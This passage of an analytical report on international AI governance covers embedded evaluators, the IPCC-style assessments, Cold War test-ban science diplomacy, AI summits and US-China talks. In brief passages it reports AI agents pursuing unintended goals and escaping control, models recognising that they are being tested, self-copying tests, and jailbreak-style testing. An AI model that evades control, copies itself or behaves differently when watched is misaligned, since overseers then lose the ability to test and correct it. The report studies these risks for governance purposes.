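Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce agrees that its own access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's work looks like a contract to help OpenAI, because Goodfire's reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

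A more basic objection applies to both companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

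Gyges is right that this is not bank supervision. If METR found something alarming, it could tell Anthropic and, within limits, the public, but it could not order a change or insist on staying. The arrangement can still be useful, because an evaluator working inside a company can find problems that no outside test would reveal, and officials can act on what METR publishes. Government examiners with a legal right of access could do the same job without an invitation, but a government would first have to recruit them at the salaries described above. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to pay for them and protect their access and independence.

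## International scientific assessments of AI

Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the UN panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Many governments could not staff a team of examiners even if developers gave them access. An international scientific assessment is a cheaper way to inform them, because every government can use the same one. Two such assessments now cover AI. Much of the debate over their design has been about how closely to follow the older assessment of climate change, in which governments approve the wording.

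### How the climate panel works

Two UN bodies created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and by 2024 it had 195 member governments. It does no research of its own. Each report starts with an outline, which scientists draft and the governments amend and approve. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The Bureau, a board of scientists whom the governments elect, selects from the nominees based on expertise and a balance of regions, disciplines and gender. The IPCC does not pay the authors. They work in three groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and ways to limit it. The 2021 physical science report had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 references.

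Outside experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments review the second. The 2021 report received 78,007 comments, and its authors had to respond to all of them. As Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, the authors argue until they agree on what the evidence shows, rather than voting. If they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in fixed terms. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" means at least 90 per cent.

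Finally, government delegates meet the lead authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. Any delegation can object to any sentence, but the authors can refuse wording that their chapters do not support. The delegates accept the full report without editing it. A whole cycle takes six to seven years, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

### What governments' approval buys, and what it costs

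Governments find it awkward to dispute a sentence they have already approved. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed a statement that people were having an "appreciable" influence on the climate, and the meeting eventually settled on "discernible". The new word was weaker, but because oil exporters had accepted it, negotiators could treat it as common ground when they drew up the Kyoto Protocol two years later. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) adds that the process itself is valuable because the officials who take part also work on climate policy elsewhere.

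Approving a scientific report does not bind governments to act on it. Governments asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming and approved its summary in October 2018. Two months later, at UN climate talks, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

The need for governments to agree causes delay and some loss of content. In 2014 governments removed charts from an IPCC summary because the charts grouped countries' emissions by income, which had implications for who should cut emissions. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic to get agreement. In 2024 and 2025 governments repeatedly failed to agree even on a timetable for the next set of reports.

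The IPCC tightened its rules after a 2007 report wrongly suggested that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. It adopted a policy on conflicts of interest following an outside review in 2010. Under the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), an author has a conflict if they could gain directly and materially from what a report concludes. A strong opinion counts as a bias rather than a conflict under the policy, and the people choosing authors should balance it with other opinions. The policy covers only current interests.

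### The International AI Safety Report

A six-year assessment cycle is too slow for frontier AI. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU backed a British plan for a faster report on the science of advanced AI. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, by 96 experts, in January 2025. Bengio's team thought the field was moving too quickly for one report a year, so it published a short update on AI's capabilities in October 2025 and another on safeguards in November. The second edition came out in February 2026.

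More than 30 people wrote that edition, most of them from universities and non-profit research groups. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a two-stage review. Specialists commented on early drafts, and then a combined draft went to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The companies that commented included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

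The national nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writers used it where they thought it appropriate. Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the report, so British ministers had no formal say over the text. But Britain's AI Security Institute and Bengio's Montreal institute, Mila, provided the secretariat, so the report depends on staff whom the ministers could reassign.

The countries listed as taking part in the 2026 edition include China but not the United States, which nominated an expert for the first edition in 2025. The US absence matters less than it would at the IPCC, because no government has to approve the report, but it leaves the report without the backing of the country where most frontier developers are based.

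The writers mostly record disagreement in the text, by describing competing views and gaps in the evidence. In 2024, however, the panel's Irish member published a brief dissent calling the interim report's tone "excessively negative". The 2026 report's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AI might wipe out humanity, and the sceptic Arvind Narayanan. A disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including Bengio.

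One of its precise findings is that, in early 2026, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, though they still failed at some much simpler tasks. Such figures quickly go out of date. In July the UN panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, a figure in an annual report would be three to eight times too low by the next edition.

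Other findings mainly concern what remains unknown. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That result is far weaker than evidence that the models would help. The report also warned that testing before release had become less reliable because models more often recognised that they were being tested. Tests could therefore miss a dangerous ability, which is a serious problem for the AI Security Institute and similar bodies.

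There is some evidence that governments and their advisers use the report. The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and it was due to feature at India's AI summit that month. The California report on frontier AI cited the first edition, and the UN panel cited the second. It is much harder to find a decision that the report changed.

Bengio's team does not appear to have announced a third edition of the International AI Safety Report by early December 2026, although the first two came out in January and February. Pouget and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a permanent host should take over the report, perhaps the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes. The report still had the same British and Canadian secretariat in 2026.

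### The UN's scientific panel

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel must report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and it can publish shorter briefs when it thinks they are needed. It may not study military uses of AI. Its reports are supposed to be relevant to policy but not to recommend specific policies.

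According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to be members, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any country. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 for three years by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Guterres called the appointments a "foundational step" (Euronews, 2026).

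At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio as co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio now leads both international assessments and sits on the EU's scientific panel. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to his report. This overlap helps the two projects avoid duplicating work, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

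The panel had about three months to write its first report. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report covers far more than Bengio's other report, including children's safety, farming and elections. In one example, a translation system told speakers of Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia, that they had received insecticides through a drip. The original text was about antibiotics. A report limited to risks from the most capable models would probably have left this example out.

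The members also could not say with confidence whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive, or how AI will affect employment. They found that AI was making it easier for people with little expertise to develop biological weapons, but that the size of this risk was poorly understood.

The panel's first brief, published on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York, was much faster and more pointed. It dealt with the Hugging Face break-in, which took place between May and July 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The press release for the brief, the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), identifies three conditions that came together: the agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it,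 and an environment that let them. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

The brief did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to expect AI to stay controllable. The press release was less careful, saying that the traditional way of safeguarding AI "is unravelling". That is a strong conclusion to draw largely from one incident, even though the panel compared that incident with other research. The brief also came out as an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. A second brief, on how countries can build the skills and infrastructure to benefit from AI, had come out by 20 November, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

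Reactions to the July report were mixed. *AI Will Affect Everyone’s Future. Its Governance Can’t Belong to a Few*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, welcomed it as an alternative to the G7 meeting in June, where heads of state met technology executives while the rest of the world watched. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, called the report a "citation collage" that avoided taking a position. That is partly a complaint about the panel's mandate, which rules out recommendations.

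Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the report's definition of AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act, which does not mention the people who design and train them. Salvaggio thinks other policymakers will copy this definition and lose sight of who is accountable. The definition is at odds with the panel's own finding that the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment.

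### Independent of whom?

Governments argued about the panel's independence before it existed. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence it. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so the resolution is vague and the panel has to write most of its own procedures, whereas at the IPCC governments decide the procedures together.

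Pouget and colleagues had recommended that the UN's assessment be slow, broad and closely tied to governments, like the IPCC's, because they saw the UN's main advantage as having every government as a member. They wanted a separate group of scientists to write a quick annual report on the most advanced AI. Instead, there are now two quick reports by independent scientists and none that governments have approved. The UN panel's work is probably sharper without government approval, since the United States would be very unlikely to approve the brief on OpenAI line by line, but it also means that no government has to defend the findings as its own.

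In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the panel was independent of governments. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members, and the panel's deadlines follow a political calendar. The UN has partly addressed this concern. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government, and nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. The secretariat's drafting staff answer to the panel on content. However, the office that coordinates the secretariat has its own role in AI policy, and Tucker and colleagues want a stricter separation.

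Independence from companies had much wider support among governments but is harder to achieve. Oweke counted four members whose main job was at a large American technology company. They would probably be ineligible for the EU's scientific panel, which bars anyone who works for an AI provider. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2025 *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have excluded people with direct ties to industry or government from the main committee, but allowed a few people from industry to join its working groups. Company employees could still contribute their inside knowledge as reviewers, as they do for Bengio's other report.

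Funding is a further problem. The July report acknowledges support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on a technology fortune, but does not give the amounts or any conditions. Members must declare their interests to the UN, but the report does not include the declarations. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. They asked the UN to publish the declarations and the size of each donation, pool the donors' money, and set up a committee that could stop members from working on subjects where they had a conflict of interest. The European Medicines Agency keeps a public database of its experts' interests, while the IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential and has a committee review them.

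The issue became more urgent on 25 September, four days after the brief on OpenAI. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI the panel had assessed. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to the British news site's headline. The UN generally maintains that disclosure and service in a personal capacity keep the panel's advice impartial. It does not appear to have published the members' declarations of interest by early December 2026.

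Ties of this kind are common because a few donors pay for much of the research on AI safety. For example, Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, received early funding from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Under the IPCC's definition, such a grant would be a conflict only if the member stood to gain directly from the panel's conclusions. The brief on Hugging Face did not favour OpenAI's investors, though an investor in a competitor might have welcomed it. Readers can't judge these ties without knowing who has received money from whom, so publishing the declarations would be a simple and sensible remedy.

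### The three assessments compared

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Six to seven years for a full cycle | About a year, with short updates | A report every year, with briefs in between |
| Who chooses the scientists | Governments nominate, and an elected board selects | Britain chose the chair; countries nominate some reviewers | The secretary-general proposes, and the General Assembly appoints |
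| Who controls the text | Authors write it, but governments approve the summary | The chair and the writing team | The 40 members |
| Who provides money or staff | Mostly governments; authors are unpaid | The British AI Security Institute and Mila | UN staff, three governments and a private fund |
| Government ownership | Strong | Weak | Governments appoint members but do not approve findings |

None of the three can require a government to respond. The UN panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, where governments can discuss it or ignore it. IPCC reports have more weight mainly because countries already negotiate climate agreements that refer to them. Frontier AI has no comparable treaty process.

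### Is there enough evidence to assess?

A more basic objection is that AI research is too unsettled for international assessments to work. Climate scientists have long temperature records and well-tested physics, whereas much of the evidence about frontier AI is a few months old, has not been peer reviewed, and comes from the companies that build the models. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel criticised developers for assessing their own systems, then relied heavily on developers' results for its claims about what AI can do. Experts who have read the same studies still disagree about whether AI could escape human control.

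The comparison with AI makes early climate science look more certain than it was. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC stated that the warming so far could be largely natural, and that scientists were unlikely to detect the human effect unequivocally for another ten years or more. Governments were still able to agree a climate convention in 1992, partly because the report separated what scientists were certain of, such as the greenhouse effect, from what they only suspected.

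Bommasani makes a similar argument about AI. Researchers need not agree on everything, and a good process reports how sure they are and why they differ. Knowing why they differ can help officials choose what to do next. If two groups disagree about whether models help novices make a virus, a government can pay for an experiment. Politicians have to decide when the groups disagree only about how much risk is acceptable, because an experiment cannot settle that.

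An assessment that reports disagreement can be too vague to use. Bengio and colleagues judged it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. A minister could not plan a budget from that judgement alone, and they tried to improve on it by adding scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. The UN panel's July report gives less detail about disagreement. It presents a "broad consensus" and notes that no member is expected to endorse every point, but does not identify who disagreed about what. Tucker and colleagues reasonably objected that the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements.

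The reply to the sceptics is therefore convincing in principle, but neither AI assessment fully meets the standard it sets. Both could use the IPCC's fixed terms for probability without adopting its system of government approval, and both could state what evidence would settle each dispute. Some of that evidence is in frontier AI companies' internal test results, which neither group has the power to demand.

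## Summits, and talks between scientists of rival states

The scientists who write an international assessment speak for themselves. Governments that distrust each other sometimes want their own scientists to agree on facts with the other side's, which is harder. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this in 1958, while arguing over a nuclear test ban.

### The Geneva Conference of Experts

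Fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere had made a test ban popular. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Before signing anything, the United States wanted a reliable way to detect cheating, while the Soviet Union suspected that foreign inspectors would be spies. President Eisenhower proposed that experts first work out which tests instruments could detect. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that a ban was a political question, but agreed to the proposal in May 1958. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that the Soviets thought the experts would fill in the details of a ban that was bound to follow, while the Americans wanted to know whether a ban was feasible.

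The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The American secretary of state said his scientists would need no political guidance, but the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes the three American delegates as an opponent of a ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, James Fisk.

The experts quickly agreed that explosions in the air or the sea were easy to detect from sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. Underground tests were much harder, because an explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. To tell the two apart, the experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground first moves up at every distant station, while in an earthquake it first moves down at some of them. They had data from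 only one underground nuclear test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons of TNT).

The Soviets proposed about 100 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90 per cent of events as small as one kiloton. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted it and reported that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. They did not settle who could order an inspection when the instruments recorded something suspicious.

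Treaty negotiations began on 31 October, and the three nuclear powers soon stopped testing for almost three years. But in January 1959 American negotiators, citing new data from their October tests in Nevada, told the Soviets that the proposed network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then calculated that setting off a bomb inside a huge underground cavity could make its signal up to 300 times weaker.

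Scientists from both sides met again at the end of 1959, and this time each took his own country's side. In calculating the magnitude of one explosion, the Soviets left out readings from a zone where the Earth's structure weakens the signal, while the Americans kept them and got a lower result. About 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton test on the American figures, but only 3,000 on the Soviet figures. Barth found no instruction telling the Americans to disagree, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. Hans Bethe, who wanted a test ban, defended the cavity theory alongside Latter, who opposed one.

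Later evidence mostly contradicted the Americans. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be impossible to tell from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero, so the new data had replaced a cautious estimate with a much worse one. Richards and Zavales conclude that the 1958 network, which nobody built, would have worked far better than its designers promised.

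American opponents of a ban treated the new data as proof that nobody could verify one, as the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. Eisenhower suggested in April 1959 banning only the tests everyone agreed were detectable, but Khrushchev refused. The two sides came closer after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three. In August 1963 the two countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. It required no inspections, because each country could watch for violations with its own instruments. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

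The experts' work helped governments see which part of a ban they could agree on quickly. They also settled for that part because Kennedy probably would have lacked the Senate votes for a full ban even if Khrushchev had accepted more inspections.

### What Pugwash can take credit for

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, with money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton. They brought together scientists from East and West to discuss nuclear weapons. The participants did not represent their governments, though some had close contact with them. Diplomats call such meetings "track two" because they run alongside official talks.

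One Pugwash idea can be traced fairly easily into diplomacy. At the 1962 conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic instruments, or "black boxes", to record tremors inside each country without foreign staff. The Soviet government adopted the idea in official talks that autumn. The Americans thought they might need as few as seven boxes on Soviet territory, but the Soviets would accept only three, and the 1963 test ban treaty included none.

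The best-known claim concerns the 1972 treaty that limited defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists argued at Pugwash and related meetings that such defences were dangerous, because the other side would build more missiles to get through them. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* finds strong evidence that the Americans persuaded some Soviet colleagues. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of the year.

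The evidence that those scientists then changed their leaders' minds is much weaker, because few records of the advice survive. Soviet leaders may already have decided that missile defence would not work, in which case they lost little by giving it up. Rani considers this about as likely as the scientists' arguments having been crucial, but still counts the treaty as a big win for Pugwash, which seems generous.

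The Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* credits the meetings with a background role in several more treaties. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) are more cautious in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, where they write that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. Historians have trouble establishing more than this because the meetings were informal and many of the relevant government files are still secret.

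### Four AI summits

The AI summits are official meetings, but scientists have usually attended as advisers or guests rather than negotiators. The table gives the most widely signed government statement from each summit.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
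| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley Park, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell joined ministers and company executives in closed discussions of AI's risks. In the summit's declaration, governments accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The summit's clearest result was Bengio's scientific report, since Britain and the United States had already been planning the testing institutes they announced that week.

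At the Seoul summit, Bengio's team presented its interim findings, and ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their testing institutes. Governments also said they would work on shared definitions of severe risk in time for the next summit, in Paris, but they did not produce any there.

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and held scientific conferences in the days before it. President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. The declaration called for open, inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain declined to sign, complaining that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the meeting that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity.

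India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series to be held in the Global South, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Hundreds of thousands of people took part, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). The summit's New Delhi Declaration covered training, access to computing, AI for science, economic growth and safety. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that it contained voluntary initiatives, such as pooling AI research capabilities across countries, but no concrete commitments. At first 86 countries and two organisations endorsed it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to the Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

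### The companies' promises in Seoul

The most specific promises at any of these summits came from companies. In Seoul, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model whose risk it could not keep below that level. They also agreed to publish their plans before the Paris summit.

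By spring 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a policy, according to METR. Mistral, the leading French developer, had not. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft just before the Paris summit, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and released it in August. Google's critics accused it of breaking a promise over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that promise was also made in Seoul.

It is much harder to check whether companies have kept their promise to hold back a dangerous model than whether they have published a policy. Each company sets its own thresholds, usually does the tests itself and can rewrite the policy. No outside body is responsible for deciding whether a company has broken its promise.

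Still, the promises had more effect than most summit texts. Anthropic and OpenAI had safety policies before Seoul, but Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia published theirs afterwards, with a deadline to meet. The California and New York laws now require such policies, and the EU's code of practice also calls for them. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe this as an emerging global convergence and want China to require the policies too.

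### Did the summits lose interest in safety?

Critics complain that a summit series created to deal with the dangers of frontier AI has become a trade fair. The summits' names changed from "safety" to "action" and then "impact", and the announcements were increasingly about investment. Nolan put the boost to India at $200 billion. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris text but signed the New Delhi one, perhaps because it asked so little of them.

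The French and Indian organisers had a good case for a wider agenda. Most countries do not build frontier models and cannot influence how a few companies test them. Their governments care more about whether AI will work in their languages, whether they can afford the computing power and what will happen to jobs. A government with no say on these subjects has less reason to support rules on frontier models. A summit limited to catastrophic risks would probably also have attracted fewer leaders.

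The summits could have widened their agenda without weakening their promises. Governments at the Paris summit could have publicly reviewed what each company had published since Seoul, and those at New Delhi could have set the next deadline, and both summits could still have covered languages and jobs. Instead, the detailed safety work has moved to smaller groups of officials and scientists, where a company or government that falls behind attracts less attention.

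Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists prosperity for all and the trustworthy, safe use of AI as the summit's two priorities. Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran CERN until 2025, will help shape the summit's scientific direction and diplomacy. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has said that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcome. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

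### The network of testing institutes

The network that governments announced in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had backed the plan in Seoul but did not join, and China was never a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

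The network's joint exercises have mainly tested its members' methods. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, whether it invented facts when summarising text, and several languages. They found that small differences in how testers set up the same test could change the score, which matters a lot if one country releases a model based on another's result.

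In the second exercise, testers put about 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay. They checked whether the models would help with crimes or reveal private information, and whether simple tricks could get round their safeguards. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Another AI model marked the answers, but human reviewers often disagreed with its marks, so the testers recommended keeping people involved.

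In 2025 the members moved on to testing AI agents. Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive data, and Britain on cyberattacks. The members again learned more about testing than about the models. For example, an agent may appear able to carry out an attack only if it is given enough attempts.

These results are useful, but none of the exercises jointly tested an unreleased frontier model. Besides the members' unequal legal powers and staff, another likely obstacle is that findings about new models can be commercially sensitive or affect national security, as *AI Safety Institutes* noted in 2024. Britain and the United States have tested an unreleased model together, but they are close allies and had the developer's consent.

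### How China brings scientists into AI policy

China's leaders hear from scientists in study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen most senior officials. An invited expert lectures, the members discuss the lecture, and Xi Jinping speaks. In April 2025 the lecturer was Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Xi called for systems to monitor AI, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. Party staff choose the lecturer and check the lecture beforehand, so the leaders probably use these sessions to announce policy at least as often as to change it.

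Expert committees do much of the detailed work. In 2019 China's science ministry created one on AI governance under Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, and it has written national principles and ethical norms. Another, known as TC260, writes technical standards for cybersecurity. Its AI safety framework, which is not binding, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. In September 2025 the committee issued guidance that sorts AI incidents into four levels of severity.

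Since 2023, China has required providers of public AI services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment before release. Britain's testing institute has no power to impose such a requirement. But Zhang and colleagues note that the Chinese rules mostly target harmful content, such as output that fails to uphold "core socialist values", and ordinary security problems, rather than catastrophic risks.

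The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began in February 2025, is China's nearest equivalent to the foreign institutes. It is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies, including Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents China in discussions with foreign institutes. In July 2025 it convened the meeting where Chinese companies updated a set of safety promises. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed the first version in December 2024, and five more signed the new one. They promised to test models before release and to assess how people might misuse them in high-risk fields. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for cyberattack and self-copying abilities, but has not published the results.

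Outsiders can see the standards these experts write but very little of the advice they give in private. A Chinese scientist who disagreed with the leadership would have fewer ways to say so than Richard Garwin had when he testified against the supersonic transport.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Some of the same Chinese experts take part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the closest thing AI has to the Pugwash conferences. The dialogues began in Britain in October 2023, led by Bengio, Russell and two Tsinghua computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Participants meet in private for a few days and publish a joint statement.

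Scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 proposed limits that no AI system should cross. For example, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Developers now use AI to help build their next models, but since people approve the work, it is unclear whether this crosses that limit. Participants in Venice that September asked governments to set up institutions for AI emergencies, and those in Shanghai in July 2025 called for limits that countries could verify.

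As with Pugwash, it is much easier to establish that the scientists at these meetings agreed than that a government acted because of them. Xue Lan signed the Venice statement, and China's TC260 published a draft emergency guide three months later. But the guide uses the four-stage system that China has applied to disasters and epidemics since the early 2000s, and officials could easily have extended it to AI without the Venice meeting.

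### Official talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no way to verify compliance.

The talks resumed under President Trump in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) called this the first AI dialogue, though it was the first only within the trade talks. During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

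Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after one was sent. By early December it was still unclear whether the November talks had taken place.

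The channel will not be much use until the United States and China agree on what counts as a serious incident. An AI agent that escapes from a test in California and reaches a server in Shanghai would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether an agent that escaped and did no damage would. Scientists could start with the four levels that China already uses and work out a common scale from past incidents, without revealing anything about unreleased models. Neither government has announced that scientists will take part.
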